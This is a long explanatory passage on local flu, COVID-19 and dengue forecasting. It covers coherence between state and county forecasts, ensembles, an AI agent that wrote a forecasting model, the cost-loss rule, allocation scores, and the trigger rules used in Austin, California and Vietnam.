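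CDC's commuting links could still improve forecasts. Few people may travel between two adjacent counties, while a suburb may send half its workers to a city two counties away. CDC's model also uses data from other areas to stabilise estimates for places with few visits, whereas most of the benchmark's data covered whole states or provinces. But the benchmark results are a good reason to test a local model with and without data from neighbouring areas before relying on that data.

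### Training one model on many areas

Three flu seasons of data from one county cover only three epidemics, too few to train a machine-learning model well. Training the model on 173 areas together increases the number to several hundred local epidemics, though many of them resemble one another. Kim and colleagues used this approach for their local flu forecasts.

The county-level COVID-19 model from the previous section makes daily forecasts up to two weeks ahead. *Fine-Grained Forecasting of COVID-19 Trends at the County Level* reports that this model outperformed existing ones and could predict sudden changes such as new outbreaks. Predicting such changes would be an important advance, since most models in *SpatialEpiBench* failed to do so.

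Sharing a model across areas can also produce poor forecasts. When Thivierge and colleagues fitted a single set of coefficients to all 50 states, it was their only model that did worse than repeating the last value. Such a simple equation treats 3% of visits being for flu-like illness the same way everywhere, even though that level may be ordinary in one state and occur only during an epidemic in another. A shared model needs some way to account for these differences, for example by including each area's size or usual level of flu-like illness.

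Partial pooling is a compromise between fitting each area separately and fitting one equation to all of them. Each area can have its own behaviour, but its estimates move far from the average only when there is enough evidence from that area. This is especially useful for a new virus, when no area has past seasons to learn from.

### Making local and state forecasts add up

Separate forecasts for a state and its counties often contradict each other. The state forecast might be 500 hospital patients while the county forecasts total 620. Forecasts are called coherent when the county figures add up to the state figure. An agency that publishes incoherent forecasts will have to explain which is right, and a state with only enough nurses for 500 patients can't staff its counties for 620.

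The simplest way to make state and county forecasts agree is to discard the state forecast and add up the county ones. CDC's trend model produces its state estimates this way. Another way is to adjust all the forecasts by as little as possible until they agree. *Improving probabilistic infectious disease forecasting through coherence* (Gibson, Moran and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a nation made up of two regions with equal populations. The forecast for flu-like illness is 0.5% in each region but 1% for the nation. These cannot all be right, because the national figure must be the average of the regional ones. The smallest adjustment that makes them agree sets all three to 0.67%.

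If the true value is 1% everywhere, each region's error falls from 0.5 to 0.33 percentage points, while the nation's rises from 0 to 0.33. The average squared error falls from 0.17 to 0.11. This method can never increase the average squared error across all levels.

The guarantee doesn't cover any particular county or region. Suppose instead that the regional forecasts are correct at 1% and the national forecast is wrong at 0.5%. The adjustment changes both regional forecasts to 0.83%, so they are now wrong too. An official who cares about one area should compare the accuracy of its forecasts before and after the adjustment.

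The guarantee also covers only the squared error of single-number forecasts, not scores for probabilities. In a second example, Gibson and colleagues show a set of forecasts whose squared error falls while the probability given to the right answer drops from 32% to zero. But when they adjusted past FluSight forecasts for the nation and its ten regions, 79% of the models improved.

A model can also produce coherent forecasts from the start. *Multiscale influenza forecasting* (Osthus and Moran, 2021) describes one that forecasts flu for states, regions and the nation together and estimates from the data how much the places have in common. It won both the state competition and the national and regional competition in FluSight's 2018–19 season. The team submitted its forecasts before the outcomes were known, so this is stronger evidence than a test on old data, but it covers only one season and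 no counties.

Recent work extends coherence to hospitals and sparse counts. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Coherent Emergency Department Forecasting* (2026) trains one neural network to forecast 28 days ahead for hospitals, regions and a whole country, and penalizes disagreement between the levels during training. The network's hospital forecasts added up to within 2.0% of its regional ones, compared with 14.6% for a similar network without the penalty. Adjusting forecasts afterwards made the levels agree exactly, but the adjusted forecasts were less accurate because the forecasts they started from were worse.

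To combine forecasts for areas with many weeks of zero cases, forecasters need to add up whole probability distributions, not just central estimates. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) tested this on US state counts that ranged from 0 to 153. Adding the state distributions as though they were independent gave worse national forecasts than an established method. Outbreaks in different states tend to rise together, and ignoring this makes the forecast range for the total too narrow. A correction based on direct forecasts for the larger areas made the results competitive.

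Coherence is no guarantee of accuracy. Repeating last week's figure for every county and for the state gives forecasts that add up perfectly.

### Combining several models for each city

According to its repository, the Flu MetroCast Hub collects forecasts from several teams for each metropolitan area. Most of the data arrive early on Wednesday, and teams have until 8 p.m. that day to submit their forecasts. epiENGAGE checks the files, combines the forecasts into an ensemble and shows the ensemble and the individual models on a public dashboard. The New York City forecasts aren't directly comparable with the others because they predict visits for flu-like illness instead of diagnosed flu. New York's data are also updated daily, so forecasts for the city can use figures from the current week.

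With an ensemble, local officials don't have to guess which model will be best. In California's COVID-19 forecasts, that was hard to guess because the best model for a county changed from one wave to the next. An ensemble is rarely the best forecast in any given week, but it seldom does as badly as its worst model.

Averaging forecasts from several models improves accuracy more when the models make different mistakes. Suppose five models each have a typical error of 1 point. If their errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 0.45 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.92. Local models tend to share errors because they all start from the same noisy figure. If a city's true figure is 5% but chance raises the reported one to 7%, every model that fits the reported figure closely will be too high, and averaging them won't correct that. An ensemble of local models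 therefore doesn't replace partial pooling, though some of its models may use it.

epiENGAGE's evaluation plan asks which models perform best in each place and why, as well as where local forecasts beat state ones. The first question matters for smaller health departments, because if one simple model does nearly as well as the ensemble in most cities, they could run it themselves.

### AI-written code and language models

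*SpatialEpiBench* also describes a forecasting model written by an AI agent, TusoAI, which repeatedly changes a program, tests each version and keeps changes that improve it. The agent started with a simple neural network, was told to use geography, and worked on state-level data for flu-like illness from 2010 to 2019. It ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, using the language model Claude 4.5 Haiku.

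The resulting program beat repeating the last value on six of the 11 datasets. On four of those six, the best existing neighbour-based model had not beaten the models that used each area's own data. The program had been developed only on flu-like illness, so its success with COVID-19 data suggests that it captures something general about epidemics.

The agent tried more than 250 ways of using data from neighbouring areas, but these were not the reason for the program's advantage. When the researchers removed all of them, the program kept much of that advantage and often became more accurate. The version without them also had the lowest error for RSV, about 30% below that of a forecast that repeats the last observed value.

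These tests covered states, provinces and the RSV surveillance areas, not counties or HSAs, and the researchers did not compare the agent with human programmers given the same time and money. Haiku was a small, inexpensive model, so stronger models could probably do better. A local health department could afford a $20 search, but it would need to test the result on seasons the agent hadn't used, because an agent that tries hundreds of versions on a few noisy local epidemics will find some that fit by luck.

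Researchers are also testing how well language models forecast hospitalizations, for example in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs* (2026). These models could in principle use written local information, such as a notice that a hospital has stopped reporting or that schools have closed. But they are hard to test fairly on past seasons because their training data may include news reports of what happened. Evaluating forecasts submitted before the outcome is known, as in the Flu MetroCast Hub, avoids this problem.

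## Deciding whether a local forecast is accurate enough to act on

An official deciding whether to act on a forecast needs to know how often similar forecasts have been wrong and how much harm acting on a wrong one would do, because some mistakes are far more harmful than others.

### The record to ask for

The best evidence of a local forecast's accuracy comes from forecasts that teams submitted before anyone knew the outcome. Forecast hubs store each submission with its date, so nobody can improve it later.

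The record also has to include difficult weeks, such as those during a surge. By most measures, a model called LNQ-ens1 made the best COVID-19 case forecasts that Lopez and colleagues examined. It was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes for counties, states and the nation. But its team submitted forecasts for only about two-thirds of the study period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so nobody knows how well it would have predicted them.

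CDC's evaluation of FluSight limits this problem by leaving out models that submitted less than 75% of the forecasts. In 2025–26, 34 teams submitted forecasts of hospital admissions from 53 models, and 39 of the models qualified. Only 12 of those 39 beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. That standard is stricter than any one official needs, since a model that does badly in Alaska may still be good in Iowa.

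CDC's ensemble was one of the 12 and ranked seventh overall. It had ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23, according to Mathis and colleagues. An AI model from Google ranked first in 2025–26 (Shamsi, 2026, *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*). A first-place finish is a good reason to look closely at a model, but several seasons of good results would be a better reason to rely on it.

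These rankings cover states, Washington, DC, and the nation. A county official needs the accuracy record for the county, or at least for places of a similar size.

### Rising, peak and falling weeks

A forecast's average accuracy over a whole season can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a county's 95% prediction intervals contained the outcome in 26 of 30 weeks, or 87%. They contained all 20 outcomes while flu was low and steady and four of five while it was falling, but only two of five while it was rising, when the hospital was deciding whether to open more beds.

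Lopez and colleagues scored about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases, 97% of them for counties, made between July 2020 and December 2021. For the states, they used estimates of Rt to sort the weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases. Most models did worst in the rising and falling phases. In the rising phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50%.

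The forecasts tended to lag behind the epidemic. Teams generally predicted too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. They predicted an increase most often for weeks that turned out to be the peak. A hospital that opened beds whenever the forecast clearly predicted an increase would often have opened them late.

The baseline predicts no change, so its central estimate is too low when cases are rising. It still beat most teams in those weeks because its intervals were wider. This suggests that overconfidence caused much of the teams' poor performance, and that wider intervals could partly correct it.

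Combining models helped, but the forecasts were still overconfident. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble beat the baseline in all four phases. Its advantage was about the same for small counties as for states and the nation, while most individual models did worse in smaller places.

Flu forecasts have also been less accurate when admissions changed quickly. In the 2025–26 season, national flu admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. CDC reports that the ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals did not capture the increase in late December or the decrease in mid-January. Hospitals were probably opening overflow wards around the time of the increase and deciding when to close them around the time of the decrease. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) warned users during the season that accuracy had fallen during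 rapid changes.

German forecasts of doctor visits and hospital admissions for respiratory infections had similar problems in 2024–25. They were well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple benchmarks, but many models predicted too flat a curve and too early a peak. For example, they put the turning point for severe hospital cases in late January instead of mid-February (Schienle, 2026, *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*).

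Splitting a record by phase is slightly unfair to forecasters, because evaluators identify the rising weeks partly from the outcome. Even with a well-calibrated 80% interval, the outcome should land above the interval one week in ten, and flu will have risen unexpectedly in many of those weeks. This effect is too small to explain the COVID-19 results. If a forecast with 95% coverage misses 5% of outcomes, a fifth of all weeks are rising weeks, and every miss happens in one of them, coverage in the rising weeks is still 75%. An agency can avoid this problem by grouping past weeks according to what officials knew at the time, such as whether the last two reports had gone up.

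If a forecast fails this check, a forecast of a different measure might pass. Lopez and colleagues point out that forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States and of hospital admissions in France did better than case forecasts. Deaths and admissions follow cases, so forecasters could use reported cases as an early signal, but they had no equally clear signal for cases themselves. A hospital has to plan for admissions anyway, so it can use the more reliable forecast, but that forecast may come too late for an official who wants the earliest possible warning.

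### The cost-loss rule

No coverage figure or WIS is good enough for every decision. The cost-loss rule shows how likely a surge has to be before acting makes sense.

Suppose that acting, for example by opening an overflow ward, costs C whether or not a surge comes. A surge that finds the hospital unprepared costs L, and acting prevents this loss. If the chance of a surge is p, then not acting costs p × L on average, while acting always costs C. Acting is therefore cheaper when

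p × L > C, or p > C/L

If acting brings a loss of 1 and being unprepared for a surge brings a loss of 4, the hospital should act when the chance of a surge is above 25%. The losses should include harm to patients as well as money, and can be in any unit as long as it is the same for both.

Officials can rarely put exact figures on C and L, but they need only the ratio. They can estimate it by asking how many needless actions they would accept to avoid one unprepared surge. If the answer is three, the threshold is 25%, because a hospital that acts whenever the chance is 25% will, on average, act needlessly three times for every surge it prepares for.

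If acting prevents only a share e of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(e × L). An overflow ward that prevents half the harm of a surge is worth opening only when the chance of a surge is above 50%, instead of the 25% that would apply if it prevented all the harm. Officials who overestimate how well an action works will act too often, even with a perfect forecast.

An official can often read the chance of a surge from a published forecast. The outcome has a 25% chance of exceeding the upper end of a 50% interval. So if the hospital's threshold for acting is a 25% chance of a surge, it should act when that upper end passes the level it considers a surge. If the threshold is 10%, it should use the upper end of the 80% interval.

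This works only if the intervals contain the outcome as often as they should. Among the COVID-19 case forecasts, no model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic level. At 36%, if the misses were split evenly above and below the interval, the outcome would have exceeded the upper end about 32% of the time instead of 25%. It would have done so more often in weeks when cases were rising, because the forecasts were usually too low then. A hospital using these intervals would therefore have acted too rarely.

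The same reasoning applies when the decision is how much to prepare. Another bed is worth staffing if the chance of needing it, multiplied by L, is greater than its cost, C, so the hospital should add beds until that chance falls to C/L. With the same costs as before, C/L is 25%, so the hospital should staff the number of beds that demand has a 25% chance of exceeding, which is the upper end of the forecast's 50% interval. If the median forecast is 13 beds and the upper end of that interval is 16, the hospital should staff 16.

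Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* that the WIS can be understood as an average over many decisions of this kind, each with a different ratio of cost to loss. A hospital has only one ratio for a given decision, so a model with a better WIS can be worse for that hospital if its forecasts are good in the middle of their range but bad at the upper end.

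### When local detail improves the decision

In a hypothetical state with two cities, acting means a loss of 1 per city, and a surge in an unprepared city means a loss of 4. The state forecast gives each city a 20% chance of a surge. This is below the 25% threshold for acting, so neither city acts, and the total expected loss is 2 × 0.2 × 4 = 1.6.

A local forecast gives the first city a 35% chance and the second 5%. If these figures are right, the first city should act, at a cost of 1. The second shouldn't, and its expected loss is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The total is 1.2, so the local forecast reduces the expected loss by a quarter. The average chance of a surge is still 20%, so the whole benefit comes from knowing which city needs to prepare.

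Now suppose the local forecast exaggerates the difference, and the true chances are 24% and 16%. The first city still acts because the forecast gives it 35%, and the total is 1 + 0.16 × 4 = 1.64, slightly worse than the 1.6 from using the state forecast. The local forecast correctly identified the city at higher risk, but it led that city to act when it should have waited.

The table adds two more cases. In every case, the state forecast is 20% for both cities, and the expected loss from using it is 1.60.

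| Local forecast | True chances | City that acts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% and 5% | 35% and 5% | First | 1.20 |
| 35% and 5% | 24% and 16% | First | 1.64 |
| 24% and 16% | 24% and 16% | Neither | 1.60 |
| 50% and 5% | 30% and 10% | First | 1.40 |

In the third case, the local forecast is exactly right and the state forecast is not, but the decision is the same because both cities stay below the threshold. In the last case, the local forecast is less accurate than the state forecast, with errors of 20 and 5 percentage points compared with 10 for each city. It still leads to a better decision, because the first city's true chance is above the threshold and only the local forecast puts it there.

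The value of local detail also depends on the cost of acting. This table is based on the local forecasts of 35% and 5%, assuming they are right, with the loss from an unprepared surge kept at 4.

| Cost of acting | Threshold | Expected loss, state forecast | Expected loss, local forecast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
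| 1.0 | 25% | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0 |

Both cities should act whatever the forecast when acting is very cheap, and neither should when it is very expensive. The local forecast helps most when the threshold is close to the state's average chance, because the state forecast then gives almost no guidance. At a threshold of 12.5%, the local forecast helps by showing that the second city doesn't need to act.

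Local detail is useful only when it moves at least one area across the threshold for action and the forecast is calibrated well enough that the area usually belongs on that side. An agency can check the first condition before the season by counting how often past local and state forecasts would have led to different actions. If they almost never would have, the agency can use the state forecast and avoid the work of producing local ones.

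### Checking calibration near the threshold

Checking the second condition takes more data. The agency can collect all the past forecasts that gave a surge, say, a 30% to 40% chance, and count how often one followed. If a surge followed about 35% of the time, the forecasts were calibrated in that range. Their accuracy near 2% or 90% hardly matters for this decision, because small errors there wouldn't change the action.

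One county will almost never have enough past forecasts to check whether surges occur as often as forecast. With 20 forecasts, the observed share of surges has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the agency couldn't distinguish a true chance of 35% from one of 24%. It would need about 75 independent forecasts to do that, and forecasts for different weeks of the same flu season are far from independent. A forecast hub can pool forecasts from many areas and seasons, though areas that peak together add less information than the same number of independent areas would.

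If the local forecasts exaggerate differences from the state figure, the agency can still use them by moving each one back toward that figure. In the harmful example above, the true chances of a surge differed from the state's 20% by 4 percentage points, but the forecast chances differed by 15. Moving each local forecast about three-quarters of the way back to 20% would have given the right chances and led to the right decision. Partial pooling makes the same correction to the level of flu rather than the chance of a surge.

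### Accuracy and value in Vietnam

A test of dengue forecasts in Vietnam shows how accuracy and forecast value can diverge in practice. Colón-González, Bastos and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam*, predicted monthly cases in the country's 63 provinces up to six months ahead. They measured the value of the forecasts as

V = (E_S − E_A) / (E_S − E_P)

E_S is the expected cost without a forecast, under the cheaper of two fixed policies, always acting or never acting. E_A is the expected cost of following the actual forecast, and E_P is the expected cost with a perfect one. V is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that is only as good as the cheaper fixed policy, and negative for one that leads to worse decisions than that policy.

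In the two-city example, never acting costs 1.6 and always acting costs 2, so E_S is 1.6. With a perfect forecast, each city would act only before a real surge, at an expected cost of 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.4. The calibrated local forecast therefore has a value of (1.6 − 1.2) / (1.6 − 0.4) = 0.33, and the one that exaggerates has a value of −0.03.

The dengue forecasts had positive value in 76% of provinces one month ahead and in 65% four to six months ahead. Their accuracy was compared with a baseline forecast of each province's usual seasonal level. On average, however, the dengue forecasts were more accurate than this baseline only up to three months ahead, and at six months their error was 12.5% larger.

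These results are compatible, partly because they rest on different comparisons. The forecasts' value was measured against always or never acting, and their accuracy against the seasonal baseline. A province that already plans around its usual dengue season might therefore have done just as well at a six-month lead time without the new forecasts. The forecasts also had no value in the northern provinces, where dengue is usually absent and never acting is hard to improve on.

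Colón-González and colleagues did not know the real costs of dengue control or of outbreaks, so they tried a range of theoretical ratios between the two. They present the results as a way to find provinces where a full economic study would be worthwhile.

### Dividing a fixed supply

The cost-loss rule treats each area separately. When areas share a limited supply, the forecast has to get their relative needs right, because giving more to one area leaves less for the others. Gerding and colleagues designed the allocation score to measure how well a forecast does this.

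To calculate the score, suppose an official uses the forecast to divide K units, such as ventilators, between several places so as to minimize the expected unmet need. The best division gives every place the same chance of running out, because if one place were more likely to run out than another, moving a unit there would reduce the expected shortage. The score is the amount of actual unmet need that perfect foresight would have avoided, so the best possible score is 0.

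In one example, a forecast gives an average need of 1 unit in one place and 4 in another. The uncertainty follows an exponential distribution, so the best way to divide resources is in proportion to those averages. The actual needs turn out to be 1 and 10.

| Supply | Division from the forecast | Unmet need | Unmet need with perfect foresight | Allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
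| 10 | 2 and 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With 5 units, the second place is short by 6, but the total need is 11, so any division would have left at least 6 units of need unmet. With 10 units, the forecast sends the first place one more unit than it needs, and the second place could have used it. How the units are divided matters most when the supply is close to the total need. If the supply is far too small, almost every unit gets used wherever it goes, and if it is plentiful, every place has enough.

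A second forecast with averages of 2 and 8 predicts twice as much need, but it would lead to the same divisions and get the same scores because only the proportions matter, as in the earlier example of sharing out antiviral medicine.

Uncertainty also affects how supplies should be divided. If two places have the same median need but one is harder to predict, that place should get more when supplies are plentiful and less when they are scarce. Small areas are usually harder to predict, so if a local forecast's intervals are too narrow, planners can send these areas the wrong amount even when the median is right.

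### The test on the Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to real two-week-ahead forecasts from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, made during the Omicron wave of winter 2021–22. They imagined dividing 15,000 units among the 50 states and Washington, DC, each week, with each new hospital admission needing one unit. The figures are averages over 13 weeks.

| Basis for the division | Avoidable unmet need |
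|---|---|
| Forecast Hub ensemble | 389 |
| Each state's population | 464 |
| Best individual model | 502 |
| Baseline (latest admissions carried forward) | 594 |

Allocating units by the ensemble forecast left 16% less avoidable unmet need than dividing them by population, which requires no forecast. The difference of 75 units is only 0.5% of the supply, but it would matter if the units were ventilators. No individual model did better than the population split. An agency considering a forecast for allocation should therefore compare it with this simple rule as well as with the usual baseline.

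Population was probably a good guide partly because Omicron reached nearly every state within a few weeks. It could be a worse guide for dividing flu supplies between counties that peak at different times, and the test covered no areas smaller than states.

Models sometimes ranked differently on accuracy and allocation. For 3 January 2022, near the national peak, a Columbia University model had an average WIS of 133 and an allocation score of 669. A model from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had a better WIS, 102, but its allocation score was 1,358, meaning about twice as much avoidable unmet need. The Columbia forecasts were too low almost everywhere, which worsened their WIS but had less effect on how resources were divided. The Johns Hopkins model was more accurate in many states, but allocations based on its forecasts gave too much to places such as Pennsylvania and Michigan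 and too little to Florida and California. Over the whole period, the two scores ranked the models in broadly similar order, so a good WIS is still a reasonable first filter.

The allocation score leaves out several things that a health department would care about:

- It treats every unit of unmet need as equally bad, so a division that neglects the same poor county every week can still score well.
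- It assumes that the supply is fixed, whereas officials can sometimes buy more or move money from another programme.
- It applies to supplies such as beds and oxygen that treat people who are already ill. Vaccines would change the number of people who fall ill, and the score can't account for that.
- It assumes the official uses only the forecast. In practice, officials combine forecasts with recent data and their own judgement, and the score doesn't measure what the forecast adds.

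The forecasters also didn't know in 2021 that anyone would score them this way. Gerding and colleagues suggest that a hub could announce the score in advance and ask teams to submit the divisions they recommend. *When are predictions useful?* adapts the WIS to reflect usefulness, but Gerding and colleagues note that the adapted score isn't derived from a specific decision.

### Are epidemic forecasts good enough to use?

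Some researchers think epidemic forecasts have failed too often to guide policy. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) lists predictions from the first months of the pandemic that turned out far too high. New York's governor cited projections that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds. On 10 April 2020, when intensive care use there fell for the first time, 18,569 people were in hospital with the virus. A model for Tennessee predicted a need for 15,500 beds and then, within days, 1,232. Another model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of reopening, but 896 people died.

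Ioannidis and colleagues argue that errors in COVID-19 forecasts caused harm. Hospitals postponed important treatment, including for cancer, while many wards stayed largely empty, and people with heart attacks stayed away. Tennessee's hospitals expected to lose $3.5 billion in revenue by the end of June 2020 because of limits on surgery and a sharp drop in patients. Ioannidis and colleagues blame the errors on poor data, unrealistic assumptions, hidden methods and a tendency to publish the most extreme forecasts. They also object that most models covered only COVID-19 and left out how the response would affect other patients.

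Replying in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that the University of Washington model behind several of these examples had many problems, but thought it wrong to treat its flaws as typical of more serious models. Critics had also complained that the upper ends of older forecasts were too high, but the upper end of a forecast usually exceeds the actual outcome. In April 2020 Ioannidis had himself estimated fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season, a figure the country soon passed. Gelman, who had worked with one of the Imperial College modellers whom critics attacked, still concluded that single-number forecasts are nearly useless and that good probabilistic ones are very hard to make.

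Several of the failures that Ioannidis and colleagues list are poor evidence about short-term local forecasts. The New York figure was the high end of a projection made while infections were doubling about every three days, and the Georgia figure assumed a particular effect of reopening. When people change their behaviour, such a projection can be far too high even if it was right about what would have happened otherwise, and it is nearly impossible to check whether it was.

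But their criticism also covers short-term forecasts. In June 2020, eight models predicted US deaths for a week about three weeks away, and their central estimates ranged from 2,419 to 11,190. An official who saw only one of these forecasts would not have known how much the others differed.

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024), a later study of short-term forecasts, supports part of the criticism. About two-thirds of the case models CDC listed did worse than assuming cases would stay the same, and about a third did worse than extending the recent trend in a straight line. No type of model, including ensembles, was better than the others. Chharia and colleagues worry that putting forecasts on CDC's website makes them look officially approved.

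Chharia and colleagues tested only the central estimates, not the intervals, and only at four weeks ahead, the hardest of the four horizons. They measured errors as a percentage of actual cases, which favours low forecasts. If there are 100 cases, a forecast of 300 is wrong by 200%, but even a forecast of zero is wrong by only 100%.

Even so, Lopez and colleagues reached a similar result when they took the intervals and all four horizons into account. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states. The two studies disagree mainly about ensembles, which Lopez and colleagues found to be better than most individual models. The evidence is therefore strong against officials relying on a single model just because it appears on an official page, but much weaker against their using a tested ensemble.

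Lopez and colleagues, several of whom worked at CDC, recommend using the case forecasts alongside reported cases, hospital admissions, deaths and estimates of Rt, rather than as the sole basis for decisions. This is sensible because the forecasts were least accurate when cases were rising rapidly, and at those times local admissions may jump before the forecasts reflect the rise.

The two sides also disagree about the cost of acting, and better forecasts wouldn't settle that. Ioannidis and colleagues accept that acting on an extreme forecast is legitimate early in an outbreak, when little is known and the possible loss is enormous. They object mainly to continuing measures as costly as a lockdown after better evidence has arrived. In terms of the cost-loss rule, they think C was much higher than policymakers assumed.

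Most local flu decisions have a far lower C. A forecast too unreliable to justify cancelling a week of operations may still be reliable enough to justify asking nurses whether they could work extra shifts.

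## Turning forecasts into local rules for action

A hospital manager can decide week by week whether to ask nurses about extra shifts, but closing restaurants or sending volunteers into thousands of homes requires many people to act together, and there is little time to argue once cases are rising. Officials therefore often set a trigger in advance, meaning a forecast or surveillance value at which an action begins or ends.

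A local rule can use current data as its trigger instead of a forecast. In Austin, Texas, officials watched hospital admissions, and modellers used projections only to choose the thresholds for action.

### Austin's COVID-19 stages

In May 2020, the Austin metropolitan area, with about 2.2 million people, began using a four-stage COVID-19 alert system. In the mildest stage, blue, officials recommended masks and distancing. The strictest stage, red, could include a stay-at-home order. The stage depended on the average number of new COVID-19 hospital admissions per day over the previous week.

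In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) chose the limits by running 300 simulations of the epidemic, each covering a year from October 2020. They gave each day in a stage ten times the penalty of a day in the next milder one, so a day in red counted as much as 1,000 days in blue. They then looked for the limits with the lowest penalty that kept COVID-19 patients within the area's 331 intensive care beds in at least 95% of simulations. These limits were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red.

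The table compares these limits with four alternatives in a fresh set of simulations.

| Rule | Red stage begins at | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages only | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, set to protect hospital beds overall | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
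| France's rule | COVID-19 patients in 60% of intensive care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard Global Health Institute's rule | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The French rule took effect too late in these simulations, because by the time intensive care is 60% full, many of the people who will need the remaining beds are already infected. The Harvard rule kept patients within capacity but required three times as many days in red as Austin's. The comparison favours Austin's limits, since Yang and colleagues tuned them to this model, whereas the French and Harvard rules had not been tuned to Austin.

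In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity for COVID-19 from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The modellers lowered the orange and red limits. The city entered the red stage on 23 December, and the number of intensive care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021.

Yang and colleagues, whose team included people working for the city, conclude that the move to red prevented an overwhelming surge. They also report that by March 2021 Travis County, which contains Austin, had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in Houston's Harris County. The city followed its rule and the hospitals coped, but it is much harder to say how much the rule contributed. Austin's residents may have been younger than other Texans or better able to work from home, and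 some people would have stayed home anyway once they heard that the hospitals were filling up.

### California's counties and a hospital in Tampa

California's health department launched its forecasting site, CalCAT, in June 2020. The site combined estimates of Rt, short-term forecasts of hospital patients and longer scenarios for counties, regions and the state. Officials used this information, along with other evidence, to decide on stay-at-home orders and mask mandates and to plan vaccine distribution.

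It also informed the measures in the Blueprint for a Safer Economy, which sorted counties into four tiers that determined which businesses could open and how fully. A county's tier depended on recent case rates and test results, so a forecast could not change it.

California's regional stay-at-home order of winter 2020–21 took effect in a region when less than 15% of its intensive care capacity was available. The state lifted the order when projections put availability four weeks later at 15% or more. Using current data to impose the order and a forecast to lift it makes sense for hospital beds, because a region with free beds today can still run out if infections are rising.

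Californian officials consulted forecasts, but nobody recorded what they would have decided without them, so the forecasts' effect on infections or deaths is unknown.

CalCAT now covers flu and RSV as well as COVID-19. According to the California Department of Public Health's *Modeling Communicable Diseases to Inform State and Local Response*, users can view a county's COVID-19 Rt alongside its neighbours' or build their own region from several counties.

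Modellers turned county forecasts of COVID-19 cases into forecasts of the resources Tampa General Hospital in Florida would need, and the hospital used these for planning. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report that the hospital could then allocate its resources accurately, continue planned surgery largely uninterrupted and avoid building costly overflow capacity in the first two waves.

The account of Tampa General comes from the modellers themselves, and it includes no comparison with a similar hospital that lacked the forecasts. Tampa General might have had enough beds without them. The evidence that the forecasts helped would be stronger if managers had written down a plan to build an overflow ward and then dropped it because of the forecast.

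### Dengue warnings in Vietnam

In Vietnam, a forecast has triggered local action against dengue. Health workers there normally respond to reported cases by spraying insecticide within 200 metres of a case, and they treat the whole village if, for example, there are more than 150 cases per 100,000 people in two consecutive weeks. This response is often late because many infected people have no symptoms but can still pass the virus to mosquitoes.

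The national forecasting system, D-MOSS, which grew out of the model that Colón-González and colleagues tested, covers whole provinces. But districts carried out mosquito control, and a province in the Mekong Delta typically has seven to 15 of them. Areed, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control*, therefore forecast dengue for 112 districts, one to three months ahead. They counted a month as an outbreak if cases exceeded the 95th percentile for that district and time of year. Three months ahead, the forecasts classified 69% of months correctly in 2017–2022, compared with 58% for a simple seasonal model. Accuracy ranged from 77% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, when dengue returned at an unusual time after the pandemic.

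The warning system built on this model, E-Dengue, ran as a pilot in two southern provinces from September to December 2025. When it predicted an outbreak, volunteers visited homes to help residents remove standing water where mosquitoes breed. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (*Barriers in operating proactive source reduction informed by an early warning system*, 2026) interviewed 15 people who took part, from provincial officials to volunteers.

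The main obstacle was that local governments were reluctant to spend money on a predicted outbreak when no regulation required it. Without directions from the health ministry, one provincial doctor said, "we don't dare to come up with something ourselves". Another participant said local leaders needed to see something like an official epidemic threshold. There were also practical problems: volunteers had three days to cover large areas, many residents were out at work, and families who depended on stored water didn't want to empty their jars.

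The interviews show that health workers acted on the warnings and reveal what got in their way, but they can't show whether fewer people caught dengue. Southern Cross University's *Can dengue outbreaks be predicted?* (2025) states that early action in the pilot provinces reduced outbreaks, but it gives no figures. In the same article, one of the system's developers says the critical test will be a randomized trial planned for 2026 to 2028.

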